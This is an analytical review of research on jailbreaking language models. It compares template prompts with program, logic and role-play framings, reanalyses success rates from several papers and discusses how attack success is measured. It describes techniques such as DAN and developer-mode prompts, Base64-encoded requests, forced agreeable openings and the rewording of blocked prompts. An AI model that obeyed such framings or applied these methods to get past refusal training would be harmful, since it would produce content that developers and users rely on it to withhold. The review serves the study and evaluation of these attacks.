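# Why program, logic and role-play framings can jailbreak models that resist template prompts

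## Template prompts, complex scenarios and two explanations of why they work

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a language model to produce content that its developers trained it to refuse. The model can usually produce that content because of how it was first trained. A large language model such as OpenAI's GPT-4 or Anthropic's Claude first learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous body of text, much of it from the internet, including material that companies don't want their chatbots to repeat. Developers later train the model to refuse, using a much smaller amount of training.

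*A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (Peláez-González, Herrera-Poyatos et al., 2025) describes the usual training sequence. After the prediction stage, the model learns to imitate sample answers that crowdworkers wrote. Then, in preference training, people rank several answers to the same prompt, and an algorithm shifts the model towards the kind they ranked highly. The better answer is the more helpful one if the request is ordinary and a refusal if it is harmful. Anthropic split this work between crowdworkers who picked the most helpful and honest answers and others who deliberately provoked harmful answers and ranked those. The model extrapolates from examples of refusal instead of acquiring a list of banned topics, and developers mostly find out how far it extrapolates by testing it.

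*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) formalizes the definition. Given a prompt P that asks for something the model should refuse, a jailbreak attack submits a modified prompt P′ to try to get an on-topic answer to P. The framing is everything around the request in P′ that changes what task the model seems to be doing. Researchers usually report an attack success rate (ASR), the share of attempts that a judge (a person, a rule or another model) counts as successful. This rate depends a good deal on how strict the judge is.

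### Fixed text and the task it sets

Many early jailbreaks shared on Reddit and on sites such as jailbreakchat.com were template jailbreaks, which are fixed texts with a slot for any forbidden request. A complex-scenario jailbreak instead makes the request part of another task, such as running a program, solving a logic problem or playing out a scene. People often contrast the two, arguing that models learn to refuse widely shared templates but still comply when the same request is part of a scenario.

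The contrast between template prompts and complex scenarios conflates whether the text is reused or written anew for each request with what task the text sets. A program listing with one blank string in the middle is both a template and a scenario, while a plea written for a single request is neither.

In *Beyond Fixed and Dynamic Prompts*, Kim, Na and Choi (2025) distinguish templates by how the request gets into the text. In a fixed template, the wording T stays constant and only the request q changes, so the finished prompt is T(q). In a dynamic template, a language model writes new surrounding text for every request. They propose a third type, the embedded template, in which a language model rewrites an existing template so that the request appears in several places, while keeping the template's overall structure.

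The researchers built 440 embedded prompts from 20 templates and 22 requests. To see how much the texts differed, they turned each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content. The variance among prompts from the same template was more than five times as large for embedded templates as for fixed ones. Weaving the requests into the templates does obscure some of them. GPT-4o correctly identified which of the 22 requests an embedded prompt carried 87% of the time.

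Kim and colleagues used 20 of the 78 prompts that accompany *Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering* (2023) as their fixed templates. The names "simulate jailbreaking", "program execution" and "logical reasoning" come from that study, which sorted its prompts into ten patterns. So the standard examples of complex scenarios are in a collection that other researchers reasonably use as a source of fixed templates.

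Kim and colleagues compared the success of embedded prompts only with that of dynamic prompts, so their results don't show whether weaving the request through the text is more effective than pasting it into a slot. On a four-point scale from full refusal to full compliance, embedded prompts averaged 2.40 and dynamic ones 2.29. The paper labels this average ASR, although it is a mean score, not a proportion. Dynamic prompts drew more fully compliant answers, so counting only those would have reversed the ranking.

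*Jailbreaking LLMs & VLMs* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the word "template" even more loosely. It classifies nested fictional worlds, role-play with placeholders and harmful requests inside code-completion tasks all as types of "template attack". Asking whether scenarios beat templates makes little sense under that definition.

The distinction matters because a fixed template can fail for reasons unrelated to the task it sets. A request pasted into a template may not fit the surrounding grammar, and Peláez-González and colleagues point out that the model may then misunderstand what it should do. Developers can also use a simple rule to recognise a text that thousands of people have copied, and they can train models on it directly. If a famous template fails and a newly written scenario works, the new wording alone might explain the difference.

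### Four framings and their parts

Four framings recur in the experiments. The table describes the structure of each, and its last column gives each framing's class in PIAtlas, a taxonomy from *SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026).

| Framing | Structure | Class in PIAtlas |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated mode | The prompt tells the model to act as if it were in an unrestricted or privileged state, such as a developer mode | Scenario framing |
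| Program execution | The prompt asks the model to complete code or predict a program's output, and the code carries the request | Obfuscation |
| Logical reasoning | The prompt poses a problem to reason through, and the solution contains the forbidden content | Social engineering |
| Role-play | The prompt puts a persona, a scenario and response instructions around an otherwise unchanged request | Scenario framing |

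PIAtlas is mainly about prompt injection, in which an attacker's text overrides the instructions of an application or its user. A jailbreak targets the model's own safety training instead, but the two share techniques. Damianakis and Psounis hold the request constant and identify six other parts of the text that an attacker can change: the instruction itself, the apparent source of the text, its legibility to inspection, the stated reason for complying, the situation described and the form of response required. Each part defines a class of attack. For example, obfuscation changes legibility, and scenario framing changes the situation.

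They then took 44 earlier schemes for classifying attacks on language models, including jailbreak taxonomies, and tried to place all 1,488 of their categories in the six classes. Of these, 779 fitted at least one class. The other 709 are based on something other than how the text is built, such as the attacker's goal or the delivery channel. No category needed a seventh class. This is decent evidence that the six classes cover the known ways of building attack text, but it is weaker because the people who designed the classes also placed the categories. Some placements are also guesses. For example, they put logical reasoning under social engineering, as a kind of argument, although the 2023 study that named the pattern gives no example of it.

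The mapping is useful mainly because it shows which framings resemble each other. Simulated modes and role-play both replace the situation and leave the request in plain words, while program execution changes the form of the request itself. Actual prompts rarely stick to one part, however. The developer-mode prompts that Wei and colleagues tested claim a special mode, revoke the usual policies and require the answer to open a certain way. *Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering* likewise reports that many prompts built on programs or privileged modes also involve pretending. When a role-play prompt works, the persona may therefore contribute less than the response instructions that accompany it.

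### Task pressure and unfamiliar form

Wei and colleagues proposed the two best-known ideas about jailbreaks, competing objectives and mismatched generalization. Damianakis and Psounis leave both out of their classes because these ideas concern why attacks work, not how attackers build them.

Competing objectives starts from the fact that developers train one model for several things: predicting text, following instructions and staying safe. A prompt can force a choice among them. Wei and colleagues trace the conflict to the quantity that training maximises. For InstructGPT, the OpenAI model whose method GPT-4 builds on, it has roughly this form:

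reward − β × (drift from the earlier model) + γ × (fit to pretraining text)

β and γ are weights. The reward reflects human preferences, including the preference for refusing harmful requests. The other two terms encourage the model to continue text as it would have before this training. A prompt that makes refusal look like an odd continuation, or like disobedience to a harmless instruction, brings that tendency into conflict with the training to refuse.

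To test this, Wei and colleagues instructed GPT-4 to begin its answer with an agreeable phrase. It answered 22% of 32 harmful requests, compared with 6% when the phrase was replaced by a neutral greeting and 3% when the requests had no framing. Rules against the usual wording of a refusal gave 25%, and inverting those rules gave 0%. These counts are small (22% is seven requests), and the labels show only whether an answer was on topic, not its quality. Still, both comparisons are the right kind of test because they keep the form of the prompt and change only the pressure it puts on the model to comply.

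Mismatched generalization arises because pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, which leaves the model with abilities that no refusal example covers. *Jailbroken* gives the example of Base64, a standard way of encoding text as letters, digits and a few symbols. When Wei and colleagues sent requests in Base64 and asked for answers in the same encoding, GPT-4 complied with 34% of them and Claude v1.3 with 38%. An unfamiliar format helps an attacker only if the model can understand it, and the smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo complied with just 3%, mostly because it could not read the input.

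The two explanations make different predictions. If objectives compete, stronger pressure to complete the task should make jailbreaks more successful even when the request stays in plain English. If generalization is mismatched, an unfamiliar form should make them more successful even when nothing in the prompt pushes for compliance, and training on one form should protect against little besides that form.

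Claude v1.3 fits the last of these predictions well. Anthropic had apparently trained it to refuse harmful role-play. AIM, a popular role-play prompt, succeeded on 75% of requests with GPT-4 and on none with Claude. Two developer-mode prompts succeeded on about half of the requests with GPT-4, but on 0% and 9% with Claude. Wei and colleagues describe the whole group as failing completely on Claude, but their results show the 9%. Claude even refused a harmless control request inside these framings. Yet one combination of simpler techniques succeeded on 84% of requests with Claude, and at least one of the tested prompts worked for every request. Nearly all of these prompts, including the ones that worked on Claude, were fixed texts or fixed transformations, so new wording cannot explain why some worked and others failed. The results probably depended on which framings Anthropic had trained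 Claude to refuse.

*Incomplete Prompt Jailbreaks in Large Language Models* (2026) supports the same conclusion with prompts that break off partway and invite a harmful continuation. Safety tuning on three categories of these prompts made the model more vulnerable to most of the others. The paper attributes this to the model having learned surface patterns rather than the underlying idea of a harmful continuation.

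The two explanations are hard to test separately, though, because most changes to a prompt alter pressure and form together. GPT-4 complied with 9% of requests when only the request was encoded in Base64 and 6% when the prompt only asked for an encoded answer, so most of the 34% for the full Base64 attack depended on having both, and a demand about the form of the answer is partly pressure to obey. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) combines techniques that a model resists one at a time, on the theory that the mixture falls outside what safety training covered. It treats success as support for mismatched generalization, but every added technique can also add instructions. When Wei and colleagues put the agreeable opening, the ban on refusal wording and Base64 into one prompt, GPT-4 complied with 56% of requests, an increase that either explanation would have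 predicted.

*Jailbroken* contains an accidental comparison that is cleaner than most because the wording of the prompt stayed the same. A role-play text called Evil Confidant never succeeded against GPT-4 as an ordinary user message, but it succeeded on 53% of requests when placed in the system prompt, where developers put standing instructions. The natural explanation is the system prompt's extra authority, which is a form of pressure. However, OpenAI may have trained the model to refuse this text only where users normally paste it.

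Program execution is where the two explanations are hardest to separate, and published accounts disagree about it. *Survey of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models Revealed by Adversarial Attacks* (2023) groups it under attention shifting, which it attributes to the language-modelling objective outweighing the training to refuse, a case of competing objectives. Damianakis and Psounis classify it as obfuscation, which they say works because safety measures mostly cover plain text while the model can still read other forms. This is mismatched generalization, though they don't use the term. Both accounts could be right, since code is an unusual place for a harmful request and a half-finished program also prompts the model to complete it. An experiment to separate the two explanations would have to vary the code and the demand for output independently.

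Current benchmark data slightly favour the pressure explanation. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) tested eight open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) on 264 harmful requests, first directly and then inside known jailbreaks. Across the eleven attacks they scored, unsafe answers rose from 11.08% to 18.65%. The two most successful categories were role-play and templates (counted as one category) and wrappers and schemas, which put the request in a structured container. Techniques that only disguise the surface of the request were less successful. This is weak evidence, because the eleven attacks are spread over eight categories, so most category averages rest on one or two attacks, and because a structured container is an unfamiliar form as well as a task. Three of the larger models gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than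 to direct requests. Maple and colleagues suggest that these models may refuse whatever looks like a jailbreak, much as Claude v1.3 did with the harmless control.

### Weak spots inside the trained region

Peláez-González and colleagues add a third explanation, lack of robustness. They picture pretraining as a large region of possible text containing two smaller, overlapping regions, one for the helpful examples used in preference training and one for the harmful examples. Competing objectives operate where the two smaller regions overlap, and mismatched generalization operates outside both. Lack of robustness operates inside the harmful region, where the examples are too sparse in places to determine the model's behaviour. There a typo, a synonym or a string of odd characters can turn a refusal into an answer, without adding a competing objective or a really new kind of input.

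The last two are hard to tell apart. Wei and colleagues classify swapping a sensitive word for a synonym as mismatched generalization, while Peláez-González and colleagues classify it as a failure of robustness. Which label is right depends on what the training examples cover, and developers of closed models do not publish those examples.

The third explanation makes comparisons between templates and scenarios harder to interpret. If a model refuses a well-known template but complies when someone rewrites it around a particular request, the rewrite might have created a more absorbing task, or it might only have changed the text slightly, into wording that training covered thinly. To find out, researchers can lightly reword the refused template without changing its task and see whether the model still refuses.

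## Ten prompt patterns tested on ChatGPT in 2023

*Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering*, posted in May 2023 by a team based mainly at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, was one of the first large tests of different framings. It ranks simulated modes as the most successful framing and program execution as the least, though program execution's last place seems to depend on a single prompt.

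The team took its 78 prompts from jailbreakchat.com, where users voted on them. Three researchers labelled the prompts independently, starting from eight patterns in an online guide, then met to settle disagreements and revise the list. They grouped the final ten patterns into three types. Pretending changes the situation but still asks the model to answer the question. Attention shifting also changes the task, so the model continues a text or works out what a program prints. Privilege escalation, which includes the simulated modes, tells the model that its restrictions no longer apply.

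The researchers wrote 40 questions, five for each of eight uses that OpenAI's policy prohibited. They put every question into every prompt and sent each combination five times to GPT-3.5 Turbo and five times to GPT-4, for a total of 31,200 queries. They then checked by hand which responses broke the policy.

Simulated jailbreaking succeeded in 93.5% of attempts and the superior-model pattern, which includes developer-mode prompts, in 93.3%. Role-play reached 87.4%, logical reasoning 71.75% and program execution 69.0%. The researchers say program execution did badly because ChatGPT sometimes misunderstood the prompt and explained the program instead of answering the question inside it. They suggest that the top two patterns did well because their prompts were complex. If complexity accounts for both the best and the worst results, it explains little unless we can tell in advance which kind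 will confuse the model.

### Questions that needed no jailbreak

Two of the eight categories, political campaigning and high-risk government decisions, were on OpenAI's list of prohibited uses. The models nevertheless answered every question in them, such as how to appeal to young voters, with or without a jailbreak, so a quarter of each pattern's attempts were bound to succeed. The researchers noticed this and declined to draw conclusions about the two categories, but they left them in the averages.

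The table shows the published rates beside rates recalculated from the paper's counts for the other six categories. The counts also give the number of prompts, since each prompt accounts for 25 attempts per category.

| Pattern | Type | Prompts | All eight categories | Six restricted categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated jailbreaking | Privilege escalation | 2 | 93.5% | 91.3% |
| Superior model | Privilege escalation | 10 | 93.3% | 91.1% |
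| Research experiment | Pretending | 2 | 92.8% | 90.3% |
| Translation | Attention shifting | 1 | 89.5% | 86.0% |
| Assumed responsibility | Pretending | 62 | 88.1% | 84.1% |
| Character role-play | Pretending | 70 | 87.4% | 83.2% |
| Sudo mode | Privilege escalation | 2 | 85.0% | 80.0% |
| Text continuation | Attention shifting | 3 | 79.8% | 73.1% |
| Logical reasoning | Attention shifting | 2 | 71.8% | 62.3% |
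| Program execution | Attention shifting | 2 | 69.0% | 58.7% |

The order stays the same, but the gap between first and last grows from about 25 points to 33.

These figures appear to cover only GPT-3.5, although the paper doesn't say so. The single translation prompt has 25 attempts per category, which is five questions put to one model five times each. That model can't be GPT-4, because in five categories the role-play prompts alone had more successes than the paper reports for all 78 prompts on GPT-4. For harmful content, the role-play prompts had 1,393 successes, compared with 882 for all prompts on GPT-4.

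The figures don't fit GPT-3.5 perfectly either. In the category for unlawful practices, such as prescribing medication without qualifications, the role-play prompts had 1,284 successes. The other eight prompts could have added at most 200, for a total of 1,484, but the paper reports 1,546. Either someone miscounted or the two sets come from different runs. The discrepancy is too small to change the overall picture, but it is a reason not to read much into differences of a few points.

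The patterns also overlap. The 78 prompts have 156 pattern labels, an average of two each, and all but two of the prompts involve pretending, including 13 of the 14 that claim special privileges. The eight-point lead of simulated modes over role-play is therefore mostly a lead of pretending with a claim of privilege over pretending without one.

### One prompt behind three low scores

With only two prompts each for program execution and logical reasoning, it is possible to work out roughly how each prompt did. For every question, *Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering* gives the average number of successes out of five for the prompts in a pattern, along with a spread. If there are two prompts, these two numbers determine both scores. An average of 2.5 with a spread of 2.5, for example, means that one prompt succeeded five times and the other never did. (The paper calls the spread a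 variance, but only a standard deviation gives whole numbers of successes.)

Across the 30 questions in the restricted categories, the higher scores total 139 successes out of 150 for program execution and 150 out of 150 for logical reasoning. The lower scores total 37 for each pattern and are the same for both patterns on every question.

The likely reason is that both patterns contain the same weak prompt. *A Hitchhiker’s Guide to Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering*, a later paper by the same team (Liu, Deng and colleagues), describes one prompt that counts as program execution, logical reasoning and text continuation. It asks the model to guess the output of a Python function that takes the question as input. The averages alone don't show which prompt had which score. But on the six questions where the two patterns' scores differ, the shared prompt must be the weaker one, and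 the simplest assumption is that this holds for the rest.

If so, this one prompt, which succeeded in 25% of attempts, put three patterns at the bottom of the table. Without it, program execution would have a rate of 93%, text continuation 97% and logical reasoning 100%, all higher than role-play. Each of these rates would be based on only one or two prompts, too few to justify a new ranking with logic first. But they show that the original ranking is not evidence that program and logic framings are weak in general. Later code framings have done much better against some models.

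The Python prompt is also one of the two in the collection that involve no pretending. The other program prompt does involve pretending, and it succeeded 93% of the time. Perhaps code alone had little effect on GPT-3.5, and pretending accounted for most of the other prompt's success. Consistent with this, Liu and colleagues report that GPT-3.5 answered 28 of 150 direct requests in the restricted categories, or 19%, so the Python prompt added only about six percentage points. But the two program prompts presumably differ in many other ways, and GPT-3.5 may have had trouble following one of them, a problem that more capable models are less likely to have.

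### GPT-4 and the DAN prompts

GPT-4 resisted the prompts better than GPT-3.5. In the six restricted categories, the success rate fell from 82.9% to 66.1%, and for harmful content it fell from 73% to 45%. Based on the counts for GPT-4, its average over all eight categories was 74.6%. The paper's text mistakenly gives this average as 87.2%, which is GPT-3.5's rate.

GPT-4 also refused direct requests more often, answering only 8 of 150 in the restricted categories (5%). Compared with each model's baseline, the jailbreaks raised the answer rate by about 61 percentage points on GPT-4 and 64 on GPT-3.5. Much of GPT-4's advantage may therefore have come from refusing more often in general, with only slightly better resistance to the framings themselves. The researchers suggest that GPT-4's better understanding of its own output helps it refuse, but they could not test this from outside the model.

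The same paper also tests several versions of DAN ("Do Anything Now"), a prompt that tells ChatGPT to play a character bound by no rules. Out of 200 attempts each, DAN 5.0 succeeded 93 times, DAN 7.0 196 times, DAN 8.6 197 times and DAN 9.0 every time. Excluding the 50 attempts in unrestricted categories, DAN 5.0 succeeded in 43 out of 150, or 29%, compared with at least 97% for the other three. The gap between DAN 5.0 and the later versions is far larger than the gap between any two patterns in the table.

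The researchers attribute the difference to a cycle in which OpenAI keeps blocking older versions and users keep writing new ones. This is plausible, but the paper lists the same creation date, 25 February 2023, for versions 5.0, 7.0 and 8.6. Version 5.0 might have been weaker from the start. Distinguishing the two explanations would have required testing it on an older ChatGPT.

For *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) gathered 1,405 jailbreak prompts that people had shared between December 2022 and December 2023, and grouped them by how few edits turn one into another. The earliest large group contains the original DAN and its close variants. It first appeared on Reddit on 8 January 2023 and stopped spreading after October. A later group adds a developer mode, an order to ignore earlier instructions and a demand that the model make up any answer it doesn't have. Its prompts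 average 934 tokens, compared with 426 for the first group.

After OpenAI released a new version of ChatGPT on 6 November 2023, 71% of the prompts that Shen and colleagues tested succeeded less than 10% of the time. The researchers then altered some of the words in the most effective prompts. The success rate rose from 48% to 52% when they changed 1% of the words, to 78% at 5% and to 86% at 10%. Changing one word in ten is unlikely to give the model a very different task, so the new protection seems to have depended heavily on exact wording, at least for these prompts. The result is weaker evidence about the prompts that the update had blocked almost completely, since the altered prompts had worked nearly half the time even before the changes.

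### The ranking in later tests

*SHIELD* (2024), a separate evaluation of whether models reproduce copyrighted text, reused 76 of the 78 prompts on several companies' models, after replacing "ChatGPT" and "OpenAI" with the relevant names. It left out the two prompts that need more than one turn of conversation.

The original team ran the most direct check on the 2023 ranking by retesting all 78 prompts on newer versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Overall success fell to 53% on GPT-3.5 and 30% on GPT-4, and the order of the patterns changed. On GPT-3.5, research experiments came first at 82% and translation second at 76%. Program execution rose from last to third with 54%, but the lowest pattern, sudo mode, was at 48.5%, so neither its new rank nor its old one means much.

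On GPT-4, text continuation had the highest average success rate at 40%, followed by logical reasoning at 34%. Simulated jailbreaking, which ranked first in 2023, was last at 19%. These averages include the government category, where every prompt succeeded. Without that category, logical reasoning falls to about 25% and simulated jailbreaking to about 7%.

Liu and colleagues measured the change between older and newer versions with Cliff's delta, a statistic that runs from −1 to 1 and here is positive when a pattern became less effective. For GPT-4, it was 0.65 for sudo mode, 0.59 for simulated jailbreaking, 0.32 for program execution and 0.16 for logical reasoning. Liu and colleagues write in their discussion that logic and program prompts became more likely to draw out harmful content, but these positive averages mean that they became less effective, though by a smaller amount than the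 other two. OpenAI may have concentrated on the best-known simulated modes. Another possible reason is that the Python prompt already failed most of the time on GPT-3.5, and may have had little room to become less effective on GPT-4 as well.

*A Cross-Language Investigation into Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2024) shows how much a jailbreak's effect can depend on its particular text. Using the 2023 taxonomy as a guide, the researchers chose seven effective templates, none of them a program or logic prompt. They tested these in nine languages and measured the share of a model's safe answers that disappeared when they added each template. A lost safe answer isn't always a successful jailbreak, because they counted irrelevant responses as neither safe nor unsafe.

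On GPT-3.5, a simulated-jailbreaking template removed 99.8% of the safe answers, while a developer-mode template removed none. Both call for a normal answer alongside an unrestricted one, and their patterns had almost identical success rates in 2023. The developer-mode template still removed between 95% and 99% of safe answers from four versions of Vicuna, an open-weight chatbot. OpenAI had probably trained GPT-3.5 against developer mode but not against the other template.

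The simulated-jailbreaking template removed only 5.2% of GPT-4's safe answers, and developer mode removed 2.3%. The largest reported loss, 27.5%, came from a template that combines role-play with text continuation. Another template with the same two labels removed only 4.5%, so the labels predict little here either. Li and colleagues also found that, without any template, GPT-4 was unusually vulnerable only in Swahili, probably the language it had the least training in. This fits mismatched generalization, but it concerns the request's language, not its framing.

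### A larger collection

Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Don't Listen To Me*, sorted a broader sample of 448 prompts into five categories that resemble the 2023 patterns. They combined the prompts with requests from a set of 161 and tested them on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2. Annotators graded each response from 0 (a refusal) to 3 (a detailed answer).

| Category | Prompts | Responses other than refusals |
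|---|---|---|
| Hybrid strategies | 37 | 29% |
| Virtual AI simulation, including privileged modes | 218 | 27% |
| Role-play | 141 | 24% |
| Disguised intent, such as research or joking | 10 | 21% |
| Structured response, including program execution | 42 | 20% |

Program execution is again in the lowest category, but Yu and colleagues pooled it with translation and text continuation and give no separate rate. The differences between categories are also small. All the rates are far below those of 2023, even though they counted any response except a refusal as a success, including answers with no useful information.

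Prompt length may explain some of the difference between categories. Structured-response prompts averaged 156 tokens and virtual AI prompts 434, and longer prompts tended to succeed more often. But the correlation was only 0.21, so length accounts for about 4% of the variation in success.

The content of the extra words may matter more. Yu and colleagues changed or removed parts of AIM, the role-play prompt that had often worked on GPT-4 for Wei and colleagues. Giving the characters ordinary names made little difference. Removing either the statements that the persona is immoral or the orders never to refuse cut the success rate by almost half. Without the demand for detail, the model complied nearly as often but gave less harmful answers. This was a test of one prompt on requests for misinformation, but it is some evidence that the instructions matter as well as the persona.

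The researchers also asked 92 people to get a fake news story out of GPT-3.5, without showing them any examples of jailbreaks. Of the 46 who rated themselves as less experienced, 39 began by simply asking, and all of them failed. Most of the experienced participants imitated known prompts, often reusing their keywords. The less experienced participants used more varied framings, including one missing from the catalogue, in which the user claims to need the story to keep someone safe. Everyone who tried this got at least one detailed answer. This framing gives the model little more than a reason to comply, without using a simulated mode or a program.

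Finally, Yu and colleagues had a language model rewrite 766 of the participants' failed attempts to add pressure not to refuse, disguise sensitive wording and ask for more detail. With up to 100 tries per prompt, 729 eventually worked. The high success rate is less surprising given so many tries, and the method mixes pressure with changes of form. The other 37 were short requests of one or two sentences with no scenario, which the researchers take as a sign that insistence alone is often not enough.

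## How attack success is measured and when two rates can be compared

Success rates for similar prompts differ widely between studies, partly because researchers count success differently. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, give a definition that makes the choices explicit. A study puts n requests to a model, allows up to K attempts at each, and has a judge mark every response as a success or a failure. Then

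ASR = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) ÷ n

where sᵢ is 1 if at least one response to request i succeeds and 0 if none does.

When each request is tried once, the attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attempts that succeed. When each request is tried several times, it is the share of requests that succeed at least once, which is usually higher. Papers call both ASR. (The 2023 ChatGPT study reports shares of attempts.) The rate also depends on the requests, the prompts chosen to represent a framing, the judge and how partial answers are counted, so it can change even when the model and the framing stay the same.

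*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) sets two conditions for comparing attack success rates. The rates must estimate comparable quantities, and they must do so accurately. Published comparisons often fail one or both conditions.

### One attempt or many

Suppose a scenario prompt succeeds on 10% of attempts and a template succeeds on 30%. Over ten independent attempts, the scenario has a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of succeeding at least once. Comparing this figure with the template's one-attempt rate would put the scenario 35 points ahead, even though the template is three times as likely to succeed on any one attempt. Over ten attempts, the template would have a 97% chance of succeeding at least once.

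This calculation assumes that every request has the same chance of success. If the scenario always works on one request in ten and never on the rest, its rate is 10% however many attempts it gets. Converting a one-attempt average into a best-of-ten figure therefore requires results for each request.

Chouldechova and colleagues put 100 harmful requests to Meta's Llama 2 chat models under 49 generation settings, which control how randomly a model picks its words, and sampled 49 responses to each request under each setting. One-attempt success stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures (the most random settings), but the share of requests with at least one success rose as the settings became more random. More randomness made some requests succeed less often, but it gave a small chance of success to others that the models had almost always refused, and repeated sampling turned those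 small chances into successes.

In one published comparison, a method that varies the generation settings succeeded on 89% of requests, and a method that appends optimised strings of characters succeeded on 31%. These rates are not directly comparable, because the settings method could choose from 392 responses per request while the string method had one. A request with a 1% chance of success per attempt would succeed at least once in 392 attempts 98% of the time.

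Repeating a plain request also raises its success rate. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 unmodified requests to the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model 50 times each at a high temperature, and 83% succeeded at least once. An earlier evaluation had given 17 jailbreak methods about 50 attempts each on the same model. The best reached 88%, and most of the others stayed below 60%. The evaluation's direct-request baseline of 31% came from a single attempt. Different judges scored the two studies, so the gap between 83% and 88% means little, but many of the jailbreaks may have been no better than making the plain request 50 times.

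Nguyen and colleagues found that changing the number of attempts can also reverse the ranking of two attacks when one of them uses a fictional scenario. DeepInception, a prompt that nests the request several layers deep in a story, succeeded on 32% of 50 requests against Vicuna-7B with one response each. A method that repeatedly rewords the request succeeded on 64% with up to 25 responses. When both were limited to five responses, DeepInception succeeded on 66% and the rewording method on 16%. The rewording method also had one starting point instead of five in the second comparison, so the number of responses may not explain the whole reversal.

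### The difference within one model

Whether models that resist templates give in to scenarios is a question about two rates on the same model. For a model m, the quantity to measure is

D(m) = scenario ASR − template ASR

with the same requests, number of attempts and judge on both sides. A high scenario ASR on its own could just mean that the model is permissive. A large positive D(m) means that the model complies with scenarios on many more requests than it does with templates. Subtracting one model's D from another's then shows whether the gap is wider in one of them.

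Among large benchmarks, *TeleAI-Safety* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to this. It tested 14 models on 342 harmful requests. In that benchmark, DeepInception can represent scenarios, and the nearest match for templates is GPTFUZZER, which mutates existing jailbreak templates. The table shows half of the models, with D calculated from the published rates.

| Model | DeepInception | GPTFUZZER | D (points) |
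|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 66% | 24% | +42 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 40% | 4% | +36 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 27% | 1% | +26 |
| GPT-4.1 | 34% | 18% | +16 |
| GPT-5 | 14% | 28% | −14 |
| OpenAI o1 | 3% | 22% | −19 |
| Grok-3-mini | 32% | 61% | −29 |

D is positive for nine of the 14 models and negative for five, so the popular claim holds for most of them but is not a general rule. This evidence is rough because the comparison uses only one method for each side, GPTFUZZER's mutations produce wording that developers may not have seen, and a method that searches through mutations may get more tries than a fixed story does. The rates also seem to be averages over 19 judges, since Vicuna's rates match its averages in a separate comparison of those judges.

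### Why D needs a direct-request baseline

The direct-request baseline is needed to interpret D, even though subtracting it from both rates leaves D unchanged. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model answers 25% of requests when asked directly, 25% inside a scenario and 5% inside a template. D is 20 points, but the scenario had no effect. The difference arises because the template made the model refuse more often, as may have happened with three of the larger models in the MLCommons benchmark.

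The baseline also shows how many requests the framing could affect. If a model answers a request whatever the framing, that request adds nothing to D and dilutes it, as the two unrestricted categories did in the 2023 ChatGPT test. D can therefore look smaller for a permissive model than for a strict one.

In the main test by Nguyen and colleagues, DeepInception had almost the same success rate on Llama 2 (30%) and Vicuna (32%) under one of their judges. But Llama 2 answered none of the direct requests and Vicuna answered 24%, so the story framing added 30 points on Llama 2 and eight on Vicuna. With 50 requests per model, the eight-point increase could easily be chance. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about −10 to +26 points if the two sets of results are independent.

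The baseline of plain requests needs as many attempts as the framed prompts get. When Nguyen and colleagues sent Llama 2 the same plain requests 100 times each, the success rate under that judge rose from zero to 50%.

Some baselines are high because the requests aren't harmful. In the evaluation of 17 jailbreaks, direct requests in some categories succeeded 80% to 94% of the time. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed the evaluation's 160 requests. The adult-content requests included a question about how to use dating apps successfully. They judged that answering the ten political requests would clearly break OpenAI's policy in one case, arguably in seven and clearly not in two. Chen and colleagues avoided much of this problem by keeping only requests that well-aligned models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 consistently refuse. Weaker models may still answer some of them directly, so each model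 needs its own baseline.

### Several prompts and a confidence interval

A framing is a class of prompts, and one prompt can be a poor guide to the rest. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026) tested this in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* using PAIR, an attack in which a second language model repeatedly revises a prompt based on the target's answers. PAIR comes with three templates for instructing the attacking model, which use role-play, logical appeals and endorsements from authority. They aren't template jailbreaks, because they are given to the attacking model and not the target. The researchers ran each template on 100 requests for up to three rounds.

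On Mistral-7B, role-play succeeded on 53% of requests, logical appeal on 55% and authority on 69%. At least one of the three templates succeeded on 88%. On the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B, the best template succeeded on 75% and at least one of the three on 93%. Maple and colleagues call this combined figure union coverage and argue that papers should report it alongside the best single template's result.

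They interpret the gap as evidence that different templates work on different requests, but three templates also get three times as many attempts as one. If each template had succeeded independently at its own rate, at least one would have worked on 93% of requests on Mistral and 96% on Qwen, slightly more than they observed. Running the best template three times would have shown how much of the gain came from variety. The result is still a good reason not to judge a framing by one prompt, particularly if a paper compares the best of many scenarios with a single template.

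Maple and colleagues also propose a Variant Sensitivity Measure, which is (best ASR − mean ASR) ÷ best ASR. It is zero when all versions of an attack do equally well and approaches one when a single version accounts for nearly all the success. For an attack that teaches the model a cipher, the best of 36 versions succeeded on 81% of requests to Mistral and the average version on 16%, so the measure is 0.80. A paper reporting only the 81% would overstate typical performance about fivefold.

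D also needs a confidence interval, and testing both framings on the same requests makes one easy to calculate. Let b be the number of requests on which only the scenario succeeds, and c the number on which only the template does. Then D is (b − c) ÷ n, and its standard error is roughly

√(b + c − (b − c)² ÷ n) ÷ n

Suppose b is 25 and c is 10 out of 100 requests. Then D is 15 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about 4 to 26. If a second model has a D of 5 points with the same standard error, and the errors are independent, the 10-point difference between the models has a 95% interval from about −6 to 26. So 100 requests can be enough to detect a gap within one model but too few to show that the gap differs between models.

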